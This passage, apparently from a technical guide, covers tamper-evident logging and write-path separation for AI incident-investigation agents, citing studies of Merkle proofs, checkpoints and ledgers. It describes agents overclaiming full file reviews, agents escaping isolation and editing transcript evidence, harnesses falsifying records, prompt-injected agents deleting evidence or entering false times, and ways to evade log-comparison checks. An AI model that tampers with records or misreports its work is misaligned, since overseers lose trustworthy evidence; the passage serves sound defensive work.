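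### Merkle trees

Checking one entry in a hash chain means working through the chain, which is slow in a large log. Crosby and Wallach give the example of a log with 80 million events, where a classic chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event is present. Their own design, which uses a Merkle tree to combine hashes in pairs instead of in sequence, needed 3 KB.

The program hashes each of the first four entries in the example to get a_1, a_2, a_3 and a_4. It then hashes a_1 and a_2 together to get a_12, and a_3 and a_4 together to get a_34. It hashes a_12 and a_34 together to get the root, R_4, which depends on all four entries.

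An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that entry 2 is there, the log's operator sends the auditor the entry, a_1 and a_34. The auditor hashes the entry to get a_2, combines it with a_1 to get a_12, combines that with a_34, and compares the result with R_4. The auditor doesn't need to see the other entries, which is useful if they contain private information.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the size of the log adds one level. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

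A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) describes a tree in which the roots of completed parts stay fixed as the log grows. When entry 5 arrives, the new root is R_5 = H(R_4 || a_5). An auditor who kept R_4 needs only a_5 to confirm that R_5 extends the old log. If the agent had changed entry 2, the published root would no longer match the auditor's calculation, and the operator could not find a substitute for a_5 that made it match.

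These proofs are useful only if someone requests them. Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator is untrusted and warn that an operator who knows which entries nobody will audit can alter them without detection. At least one auditor should therefore check each root. Speed is not a serious obstacle, as their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, far more than an investigation agent writes.

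### Checkpoints held by another party

Auditors need an old root or fingerprint that the log's controller could not have changed. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest fingerprint, held by a party that cannot rewrite the log. It should include the number of entries, so in the toy example it would be "5 entries, 943".

With that checkpoint, an auditor can detect each of the attacks on the chain. A log missing its last entry has four entries instead of five. A log rewritten to show 03:00 ends in 265 instead of 943. The auditor can detect the rewrite without having seen the original entries, but needs a separate copy to recover them.

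A checkpoint does not cover anything written after it. If the company sends one every hour on the hour, the agent can open the case at 03:30, delete E2 at 03:52 and rewrite the log before anyone outside receives the 04:00 fingerprint. More frequent checkpoints shorten this window. Schneier and Kelsey say designers can adjust the interval according to how often they expect someone to take over the machine.

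Logging machines can also hold checkpoints for one another. In one of Schneier and Kelsey's extensions, each machine records the other's latest fingerprint in its own log. Someone who later rewrites one log would have to rewrite the other as well to avoid detection. This requires almost no overhead, but it adds little protection if the same administrator controls both machines.

Tampering is harder to detect when the log's controller keeps two versions of the log. The controller could show the insurer a version that puts first access at 02:14 and the regulator one that puts it at 03:00. Each version would pass its own checks because each is a properly built log. This is called a fork, and the only way to detect it is to compare the versions that different readers received.

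Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging website certificates, identified the danger and proposed that readers exchange roots, but left the method to later work. NovaFabric instead has independent witnesses sign each checkpoint. The operator cannot give two readers different histories if readers accept only checkpoints signed by enough witnesses and the witnesses do not collude. The insurer and the regulator could more simply compare the last fingerprint each received.

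### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder* (September 2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner measured what each of these layers adds. Their prototype records every action an AI agent takes, including the proposed tool call, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It links the records in a hash chain, builds a Merkle tree for each batch of 100, and publishes a fingerprint for each batch on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain so that no single party can easily rewrite it.

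The researchers generated a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

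There were no false alarms. The figures were 90% because the hash chain missed attacks on the last event, which was one of the ten positions tested. It caught attacks at every earlier position, where the next event in the chain exposes the change. However, an attacker who wants to hide the most recent action may need to change only the last event.

The Merkle batches closed this gap because the recorder had already stored a hash of every event when it sealed the batch. The 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches of 100, so even the last event was in a sealed batch. But the five entries in the example case would fill only a twentieth of a batch, and until the recorder seals it, the newest entry is as exposed as in an ordinary chain. A recorder for investigations should therefore also seal a batch after a fixed time, however few entries it contains.

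Checking either version of a forked log by itself does not reveal the fork, so the researchers tested forks differently. They recorded the original log with blockchain checkpoints, produced the forked version with a separate recorder, and compared the fork's fingerprints with the published ones. The fingerprints matched in none of the ten cases. Detecting a fork this way depends on the original version reaching the blockchain first.

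The full system took about 48 microseconds for a typical event, compared with about 20 for a plain log. Sealing a batch and preparing its checkpoint took up to around 30 milliseconds, a small delay for an agent whose model takes seconds to respond. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event.

Publishing a checkpoint for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a layer-2 network, a cheaper blockchain that settles its transactions on a larger one. On Ethereum itself it would cost $6,885. These figures assume particular fees and exchange rates, so the scale of the difference is more reliable than the exact prices. At one event a second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of work without a checkpoint. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds but raise the layer-2 cost to $22.95.

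### Where to keep the checkpoints

A company can record a checkpoint in several places, including a public blockchain. A timestamping service is an older and simpler option that receives a fingerprint, adds the time and signs both. The company can also write its checkpoints to a locked bucket in an account that the security team's administrators do not control.

| | Locked bucket | Timestamping service | Public blockchain |
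|---|---|---|---|
| What it can hold | Checkpoints and the evidence itself | A signed time for each fingerprint | Fingerprints only, at a reasonable cost |
| Whom a reader must trust | The cloud provider and whoever set up the lock | The service's operator | The network of computers that maintain the ledger |
| Help against forks | Some, if all readers look in the same bucket | Little, since the service will sign both versions | Good, if readers know which entries are the company's |
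| Main weakness | The company chose and configured it | The company must keep the signed receipts | Cost, complexity and reliance on an outside network |

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits. They say a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when two organisations have already agreed on an auditor. They reserve blockchains for disputes between parties that never agreed on a neutral third party. They did not test the alternatives, so their experiments do not show that a blockchain works better than a signed timestamp.

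The advantage of needing no prior agreement is also limited, because the company still has to publish in advance which blockchain account belongs to it. The blockchain stores only the log's fingerprint, so if the company loses the log, the fingerprint proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

For the company in the example case, a locked bucket and a timestamping service are probably a better choice than a blockchain. The locked bucket keeps E2 from disappearing, which a blockchain cannot do. The timestamp gives an insurer or a court an independent date for the log's fingerprint. A blockchain makes more sense if several companies' agents worked on the same incident and the companies may later blame one another.

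An evidence store's independence from the people and programs that write to it matters more than the technology it uses. According to Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, readers of an append-only log must still trust the operator if the operator runs the log. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into AI agents that broke out of their isolation during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations in 2026. The investigators documented attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. Those agents were not investigating an intrusion, but the case is a good reason to keep checkpoints somewhere an investigation agent has no account.

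A checkpoint shows that a log existed by the time the service or blockchain accepted its fingerprint, but the events in the log may be much older. It cannot show that the entries were true or complete when the software wrote them.

### Erasing personal data

Permanent records can conflict with privacy law. E2 may contain customers' names, messages and passwords, and the General Data Protection Regulation lets people require a company to erase their data in some circumstances. Exceptions include data the company needs for legal claims, so it could normally keep E2 while a lawsuit is likely. It could not keep everything indefinitely just because its storage makes deletion difficult.

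The first precaution is to choose a retention period that matches the reason for keeping the evidence and let the lock expire. The second is to keep personal data out of the chain itself. The log needs only a fingerprint of E2, and the memory image can be kept in separate storage with its own deletion date.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, applies this separation to a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. Each row of its audit log contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and a hash of its own. That hash covers the decision and a fingerprint of the content, but not the encrypted content itself. When the retention period ends, the gateway:

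1. clears the encrypted content from the old rows,
2. marks those rows as redacted without deleting them, and
3. adds the redaction to the chain as a new entry.

The chain still verifies because none of the data it covers has changed. A reader can confirm that the gateway made a particular decision, but can no longer read the message that led to it. Kodathala acknowledges that someone who controls the database could rewrite the whole log, and provides a way to export the latest hash to a locked bucket or other external store.

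Files in a locked bucket can't be changed, so their content can't be cleared. Instead, the company can encrypt each file with a separate key before storing it, then destroy the key when the data must be erased, leaving a file that nobody can read. The Agent Flight Recorder supports this method, though Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that deleting the key for a single event is not enough if the system can recalculate that key from a master key. They also say that whether destroying keys satisfies the regulation depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details could identify someone.

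A fingerprint can be one of those details, because anyone can hash a list of likely usernames and see which one matches. A long random value prevents this if it is added to the data before hashing and erased along with the data.

Erasure methods give a manipulated agent another way to destroy evidence. If the agent deletes the key for E2, nobody can open the file, even if the strictest retention lock preserves it. The agent should therefore have no access to keys or redaction functions, and the company should keep a copy of each key until it has approved the erasure.

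Another option for old logs is Crosby and Wallach's tree, which can record attributes of each event, such as a category, and let the operator delete events that meet an agreed rule. The operator can then prove that it deleted nothing else. A company could use this to remove routine entries after a year and show an auditor that every custody entry is still there.

### Correcting a permanent record

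An append-only store also preserves investigators' honest mistakes. They can correct a mistake by adding an entry that supersedes the earlier one. For example, an entry changing the scheduled task's time from 02:12 to 02:21 would give the old entry's number, the correct time, the reason for the change and its source in E1.

Appending a correction to the log works only if readers see it. Someone who looks up the old entry directly, or exports part of the log, may miss a correction added 200 entries later. Case software should display the current version with a visible link to the old one, and include both in exports.

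A manipulated agent can use the same mechanism to add an entry stating that first access was at 03:00 and that this supersedes 02:14. An append-only store will accept the entry if the agent's account is allowed to add corrections. The true time stays in the log, which is much better than an edit that erases it, but if the software hides superseded entries by default, the morning shift will see only 03:00. Changes to important facts, such as the time of first access, should stay marked as disputed until an analyst has compared both versions with the source.

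## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete or false

Suppose the company in the example case keeps its custody log in an append-only store, links the entries in a hash chain and sends a checkpoint to an outside service every minute. At 03:44 the agent copies E3 to another folder and submits no custody entry. Every later check of the log will succeed, because nobody has changed anything in it.

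This log has integrity, since its entries are the same as when the software wrote them, but it lacks completeness, since an entry that should be there is missing. A log can also have integrity and be false. If the agent enters 03:00 as the time of first access, the entry stays wrong however well the store protects it. The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A store can check only the entries it receives.
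2. The agent, or the harness that runs it, decides which entries to send and what they contain.
3. If neither sends an entry, or an entry is already false when it arrives, the store contains nothing that would reveal the problem.
4. Therefore no check on the store alone can show that the record is complete or true.

A store can do a little more than premise 1 suggests. It can reject an entry with an impossible date, but not a false entry with a plausible logon time, such as 03:00. It can also number the entries so that gaps show, but an action that never reaches the store gets no number and so leaves no gap. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, simulated a counter at a gateway that 5% of an agent's actions bypassed. The range of totals estimated from the counter included the true number of actions in only 0.2% of trials.

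The Agent Flight Recorder protects only the events that reach it, so its log can be unaltered and still incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal for it.

A company can do the most about premise 2, which holds only while the agent and its harness are the sole source of information about what the agent did. If a component outside the agent's control keeps its own log of the same events, an auditor can compare that log with the record.

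### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a formal version of this argument. In its model, the agent and the team that runs it write their own records, and they may leave out an action but never invent one. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. An auditor applies a fixed rule to the available records and finds a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

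Take the claim that every copy of E3 has a custody entry, and two possible histories of the night:

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Exported E3 at 03:31 and made a working copy at 03:36 | The same, plus another copy at 03:44 |
| Entries in the custody log | 03:31 and 03:36 | 03:31 and 03:36 |
| Hash chain and checkpoints | Valid | Valid |
| "Every copy of E3 has a custody entry" | True | False |

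An auditor who reads only the custody log must reach the same verdict in both histories, because the log is identical. "Supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues call this the "same records" lemma.

One of its corollaries is that the protections in a tamper-evident log can never justify the answer "supported" if the agent could have made another unlogged copy without changing any independent record. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints all depend on the entries the agent submitted, which are the same whether or not it made that copy. The result assumes that the agent never invents entries, but it would still hold without that assumption, because allowing invented entries would only add more possible histories.

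Contradicting the claim is much easier, because one unlogged copy is enough. If the storage system's own log shows the copy at 03:44 and the custody log has no entry for it, the claim is false. The hash chain and checkpoints make it hard to argue that the entry once existed and somebody removed it.

Even an independent record may not settle what happened. In a case that Zhao and colleagues invented for teaching, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. If analysts could also log in with the agent's service account, it would likewise be unclear whether the agent or an analyst made the copy of E3.

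### Gaps without an attacker

Ordinary faults also leave logs incomplete. In a live experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions through standard logging software and shut down the log-forwarding programs for 15 to 45 seconds at a time. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in no log. The agent's own log was incomplete in all 277 runs that Theodoro analysed.

A hash chain does not reveal the loss of its newest entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead and records each decision in a chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed that it had saved a decision before it finished writing to disk. When Shaw crashed the database in five runs, it lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, at least one per run. Every chain still passed verification. Shaw found the losses because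 a separate program had kept its own list of requests and answers.

In its normal configuration, the service saves each decision to disk before it answers. Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs in this configuration, covering 155,946 requests and 13 kinds of fault. A harness could likewise write the custody entry for a copy of E3 before it makes the copy. But the log may then list actions that never happened. In Shaw's tests, the service recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer. A custody log written this way therefore needs one entry for the request and another for the result.

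The team also has to decide what happens when the log is unavailable. Shaw's service can block the action or let it proceed and leave a marker showing that a record is missing. Blocking is sensible for deletions, but letting the action proceed with a marker is probably better for capturing E2, because the server's memory contents may be gone before the log is working again.

### Accounts the model writes itself

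Some records exist only if the model writes them. The harness can log every tool call automatically, but a custody log may depend on the model calling a separate tool to add each entry. A final report depends on the model even more, since the model writes every word.

Models often leave things out of such accounts even when nobody is deceiving them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five tasks that required them to review a set of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

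The transcript of tool calls made this measurable because it showed which files each agent had opened. An investigation agent that claims to have examined all the evidence needs the same check. If E2 is missing from the list of files the agent opened, its statement that the memory image contained nothing suspicious has no basis.

Reports also omit most of what an agent does, usually because people want them short. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that, across 5,851 real coding sessions, an agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know whether a bug is fixed, but a custody log must record every access to the evidence, so it should not depend on the model's judgement of what to mention.

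### One writer in sixteen frameworks

A log that the harness writes automatically avoids this problem but still depends on the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, mostly for writing software, to see whether an outsider could check their records without trusting the harness. In all 16, only the harness wrote the records. Thirteen kept nothing that met even a partial standard. The other three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum that the harness itself calculated.

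A language model did the audit and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from a second company gave the same verdict on 15 frameworks and also found none that passed. People did not check this particular property. Claude Code, which Protocol SIFT uses, was not in the audit because its source code is not public.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would stop a harness from falsifying its record. They added a chain to the record of aider, a coding tool, and modified the tool to falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that all the tests had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the record had not changed since the harness wrote it.

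They also found an existing fault in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects them and prompts the model again, but doesn't save the rejected calls or the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, rejections for this and other reasons left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of the saved records, and 19 runs had at least one gap.

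The missing calls never ran, but they could still matter to an investigation. Suppose the text in E1 leads the model to send two calls together, one of which would delete E2. If the harness refuses both, E2 is safe. But if the log omits the attempt, investigators lose the best sign that someone has manipulated the model, and the model may go on to write false notes.

### How well readers spot altered records

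Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers can notice that something is wrong with a record. They used 115 records of coding runs, each in an original and an altered version. To alter a record, they removed an entry, rewrote one or added one for something that had never happened. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions together could not reliably pick the altered one. The readers saw one version at a time. Twenty volunteers also took part, with three judging each record and the majority deciding.

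| Reader | Unaltered records flagged | All altered records flagged | Removed entries | Rewritten entries | Added entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 49% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 49% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 85% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Human panel | 10% | 37% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini had the highest detection rate, at 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered records. Claude flagged only about 5% of the unaltered records but missed half of the alterations. Even that false alarm rate would be a burden in practice. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Claude would flag about five of them along with about 51 unaltered ones.

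*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that a detection rate can be misleading on its own. A small model that read only the user's request and the agent's final reply "detected" 34% to 76% of faults that affected neither. It could not have detected any of them, because it saw the same text as in the faultless runs. When told to check every step, the same model found all of these faults and flagged none of 100 faultless runs. Checking each step is therefore worthwhile, but it works only if the record contains evidence of the fault.

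Omissions often leave no such evidence. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models whether aider's records were faithful to what had happened. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude identified all 14 invented statements, apparently because each reported a test run for which the record contained no output.

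The three models that read the record were still good at finding the software fault, which is what people usually consult a record for. They identified it in 74% to 91% of runs with the record, compared with at most 17% with only the final code. However, they greatly overestimated how well the record supported their answers. Gemini described 96% of the passages it cited as corroborated by something other than the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found that only 41% were. When an AI-written case summary calls a finding "corroborated", the only support may be the first agent's notes.

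The human panel consisted of volunteers, not forensic examiners, and stronger models have appeared since. Examiners and newer models might be better at detecting rewritten or invented entries, but they have little chance of noticing that a custody entry was never written if the rest of the record is consistent without it.

### Comparing two accounts in both directions

Dai and colleagues' alternative is a ledger, a separate record that the harness cannot write to. One part sits between the harness and the model and stores every request and reply. The other part records each program that starts and each file that changes on the computer where the agent works.

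A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. Text in the ledger but missing from the record was omitted, while text in the record but missing from the ledger was invented or rewritten. In the aider test, the first comparison found all 14 missing replies and the second found all 14 invented statements. Because the program matches text, it does not depend on a reader noticing something odd.

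| Test | Alterations found | Sound records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Aider modified to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| New records from a second set of runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Third set of runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the second row makes the program look more accurate than it was. Harnesses write some text that never passes through the ledger, so the program needs a list of exceptions for it. With only the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 sound records. The third row is the fairest test, because the researchers fixed every rule and exception before the runs. The program also reported missing entries in 15 of that row's 84 records, but these were real gaps left by SWE-agent.

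The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape detection. Its 65 attempts with new text all failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. An agent could similarly repeat a real "hash matches" entry in a custody log for a check it never made. Allowing each ledger entry to support only one entry in the record stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but caused a few more false alarms.

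A dishonest operator could rewrite the ledger. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the third set of runs, and each was identical to the ledger's version. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

### When the harness lies to the model too

A ledger of messages cannot expose false information if the harness both gives it to the model and writes it in its own record, because all the accounts then agree. Dai and colleagues built this case by changing a failed software test result to a pass before either the model or the record received it, so the ledger of model traffic also contained the false result.

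The ledger's record of the computer's activity still exposed the false report, because the failed test's exit code (the number a program returns when it finishes) did not match the reported pass. This check caught all 11 runs in which there was a failure to hide and raised no alarm on 14 honest runs. In two runs, the software was still broken at the end. Claude judged both correctly from the harness's record alone, but changed its answer to "fixed" when it also received the ledger, because the false result then appeared in two places.

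The computer-side ledger recorded whether a program succeeded but not what it printed, so it would miss a harness that removed one line from the output of a successful search. The message ledger may lack the final tool result in a run, because that result may never go back to the model. The experiments covered 14 coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and nobody has reported a similar test on a security investigation.

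### A deceived model and an honest harness

In Dai and colleagues' study, the adversary is the harness. In the example case, the intruder has deceived the model, but the harness may be working as its developers intended. If so, its automatic log is much more useful than in the study, because the model can't stop the harness from recording the call that copies E3. Comparing the agent log with the custody log then reveals the missing entry.

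Comparing the custody log with the activity report is unreliable if the model writes both, because text that persuades it to skip the custody entry could also persuade it to leave the copy out of the report. A record is therefore a useful check only if the deceived model had no choice about making it. A harness log also stops being independent if the agent can edit it, for example by running commands under the same user account as the harness.

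An automatic log must also contain enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. "Agent ran a script at 03:44" meets only the lower standard. In one of Theodoro's experiments, an agent that could run scripts took about 86% of its actions through them, and the log contained one entry per script. If a script copies E3 and deletes E2, the log should preserve the whole script and preferably show each file operation separately.

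Even a perfect agent log can't show whether a claim about the intrusion is true. If the model wrongly enters 03:00 as the time of first access, the harness correctly records that entry. The agent log and the timeline then match, so a comparison like Dai and colleagues' finds nothing wrong. Only a record of the logon itself, such as the SIEM's copy, would reveal the error.

### Second writers an investigation already has

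Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. Most security teams would not have to build one from scratch. Their existing systems may already keep four useful accounts of what the agent did:

| Second writer | Edited timeline | Deleted or mislabelled evidence | Rewritten note | Skipped custody entry |
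|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case system's API log | The request that set first access to 03:00 | The new label on E1 | The request that replaced the warning | Which custody entries the agent submitted |
| Storage access log | Nothing | The deletion of E2, with the account and time | Nothing | The reading of E3 and the creation of the copy |
| Endpoint tool's command log | The searches the agent ran before writing the entry | Proof that the agent had ordered the capture of E2 | Whether the agent ran the checks that the note describes | Nothing about E3, which came from the firewall |
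| Model provider's copy | What the model had read, and the time it then submitted | The call to delete E2 or relabel E1 | The new wording, and the old wording if the model read it | The call to copy E3, without a call to log the copy |

The storage log is the best source for deleted evidence and unlogged copies, but some services record file access only if the customer turns this on. An API log may record the address of each request but not its contents, so it would show that the agent changed a note but not what it wrote. The provider's copy reveals the most about manipulation because it shows what the model read just before it acted. Companies with a zero data retention agreement will not have that copy, and others should request it early.

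Two logs are less independent than they look if the same fault can destroy both. In Theodoro's live experiment, the agent's telemetry and the servers' access logs passed through forwarding programs that failed together. Theodoro estimated how many actions were missing from both sources, using a biologists' method for counting animals. With those two sources alone, the estimated range included the true total in 10 of 277 runs. When one of the sources was the final state of the system, such as the files and database entries that remained at the end, the range included the true total in 269 runs.

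The method works from the overlap between two sources:

missing from both ≈ (only in the logs × only in the final state) ÷ in both

Suppose 40 file copies appear both in the logs and in the evidence folders, 10 appear only in the logs because someone later deleted the files, and 8 appear only in the folders. The estimated number of copies missing from both is 10 × 8 ÷ 40 = 2. This assumes that the logs record the same share of all copies as they do of the copies in the folders, which is 40 of 48.

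Theodoro excluded 23 of the 300 planned runs because of technical problems, mostly on the laptop that ran the tests. If those runs count as failures, the experiment no longer shows that the method meets its 90% target. The method's assumption that omissions are random also fits tampering poorly, because planted text causes particular omissions. In a simulation where the logs were 20% more likely to lose actions that the final state also hid, the success rate fell to 19%, with no warning in the result. A team could use the method's estimate to judge how reliable its logging normally is, but not to rule out manipulation.

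### False data from a compromised machine

The value of a second writer depends on where it gets its information. The intruder in the example case controls the file server and may be able to delete log entries before the server forwards them, or change what the endpoint tool finds there. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder cannot guarantee the truth of entries written after an attacker takes over its machine.

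This objection is serious for evidence about what happened on the server, but much weaker for evidence about what the agent did. The storage system, the case software and the model provider all run elsewhere, so controlling the file server does not let the intruder change their records of the agent copying E3 or deleting E2. The endpoint tool's central server can reliably record which commands the agent sent, but the results come from the compromised machine and could be false.

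For events on the file server, the time of recording matters. The server creates the entry for the 02:14 logon as the intruder arrives. If it forwards events promptly, the SIEM receives the entry before the intruder has much chance to interfere. The agent collects E1 more than an hour later, and by then the intruder could have changed the list of scheduled tasks. E1 is therefore weaker evidence than the SIEM's copy of the logon entry, even if E1's hash is valid and its custody history is complete.

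Evidence from separate machines also helps. The firewall measures the 40 GB transfer without relying on data from the file server. If the intruder can falsify both an endpoint scan and a log export from the server, their agreement adds little. The same problem arose in the test where the harness gave the model false information. In both cases, at least one source should observe the event from a place that whoever is falsifying the data does not control.

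Second writers can also pass on planted text. A storage log contains file names and an API log may contain whole notes, and either could include the intruder's instructions. An AI model asked to compare the logs might follow those instructions, but a program that compares identifiers, times and hashes will not. When two accounts disagree, a person still has to work out which is wrong. To prevent the disagreement, however, the intruder must falsify both accounts consistently, which requires access to a second system, not just text in a scheduled task's description.

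## Separate write paths for evidence, notes and custody entries

The single service account in the example case makes all four forms of tampering possible. A second writer can expose the damage afterwards, but the company can prevent much of it by giving each kind of entry its own write path, an approach based on theory decades older than language models. Each path has its own identity, interface and permissions.

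### Biba's rule about reading and writing

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) assigns every program and every piece of data an integrity level that reflects how far others can rely on it. Under the strictest of the several policies it describes, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. Under the "low-water-mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least reliable data it has read. Under both policies, a program that has read low-integrity data cannot write high-integrity data.

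An investigation agent routinely reads low-integrity data and writes to high-integrity records. The description field in E1 has the lowest integrity because the intruder wrote it, while the timeline should have high integrity because managers act on it. Under the strict policy, an agent trusted to write to the timeline could not open E1. Under the low-water-mark policy, it could open E1 but would then lose the right to write to the timeline.

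The levels are also hard to assign, because the team wants to protect the E1 file from changes without trusting its contents. If the store gives the whole file a high level to prevent changes, an agent can read it without dropping a level and then copy the intruder's claim into the timeline. The system therefore needs one setting for who may change an artifact and another for how far to trust its contents.

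### Clark and Wilson's checked procedures

Businesses cannot follow Biba strictly either, since orders and invoices come from outside and have to enter the accounts somehow. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, built a model from the way companies prevent fraud and error. It lets unreliable input affect protected data, but only under these conditions:

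- Only approved procedures may change protected data.
- The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.
- A procedure that accepts unreliable input must turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input contains.
- Every procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.
- Nobody who approves a procedure may also run it.

Most of these rules suit an incident record well. The service account in the example case breaks the second rule, because it can run every procedure on all the data. The third is hard to satisfy, because checking the entry alone cannot reveal that a plausible time is false. Checking claims about the intrusion requires another source or a person.

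### Information-flow designs for agents

Two designs from 2025 apply these ideas inside the agent. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, which divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other processes untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy.

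Suppose an analyst asks such an agent to add the server's scheduled tasks to the timeline. The first model writes a program that fetches E1, has the second model extract each task's name and creation time, and submits the results. The intruder's text cannot add a step that deletes E2, because the program was complete before any model read E1. But the text could make the second model return a false time. The paper excludes attacks that only change the content of an answer from its scope, and those attacks produce false notes.

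On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The drop would probably be larger in an investigation, because the agent decides what to look for in the memory image after reading the task list. A program written beforehand would have to anticipate every way the case might develop.

FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues' *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is more flexible. It labels everything the agent handles by integrity and confidentiality. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can put the text in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text in a fixed form, such as yes or no. If the planning model reads the text itself, the model's integrity label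 drops, and the policy blocks important tool calls from then on. This is close to Biba's low-water-mark policy. FIDES works less well for tasks in which untrusted text has to determine the next action, as it does in much of an investigation.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes out every branch of the plan before the agent looks at the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the defence. The paper also describes "branch steering", in which an attacker changes what the agent sees so that it takes the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. If a plan for the example case included a branch for harmless tasks, an attacker could use the claim about a backup test to send the agent down that branch without giving it any order.

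A team can avoid most of the loss in completed tasks by applying Biba's rule to what the agent writes instead of what it reads. The agent can read anything, but the case software treats everything the agent writes as a proposal. This shifts the work to whoever has to check the proposals.

### Five write paths for the example case

In this design, the agent loses access to the artifact folder and the custody log, and it can no longer change entries in the timeline or notes.

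| Kind of entry | Who writes it | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | A collection service | Request items from a fixed list and read copies |
| Custody log | The collection service, automatically | Read it |
| Proposed notes, labels and timeline entries | The agent, under its own identity | Add new ones |
| Committed findings | An analyst, or a separate service with a signing key | Read them and propose replacements |
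| Agent log | The harness, through an account the agent cannot use | Nothing |

At 03:30 the agent opens the case and requests a memory image of the server. The collection service captures the image as E2, calculates its hash, places it in write-once storage and writes the custody entry, which names the agent and the alert that started the case. The agent reads a copy in a folder mounted as read-only, which means the operating system blocks all changes to it. If the text in E1 later leads the agent to try to delete E2, it has no tool to do so. The harness still records the attempt, which should alert the team that something has manipulated the model.

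To get another copy of E3 at 03:44, the agent has to request it from the collection service. The service logs the request before it supplies the file, so the custody entry cannot go missing as it did in the original case. The agent could still paste lines from E3 into its own working folder, so the team should treat anything in that folder as scratch work and never give it to an insurer or a court.

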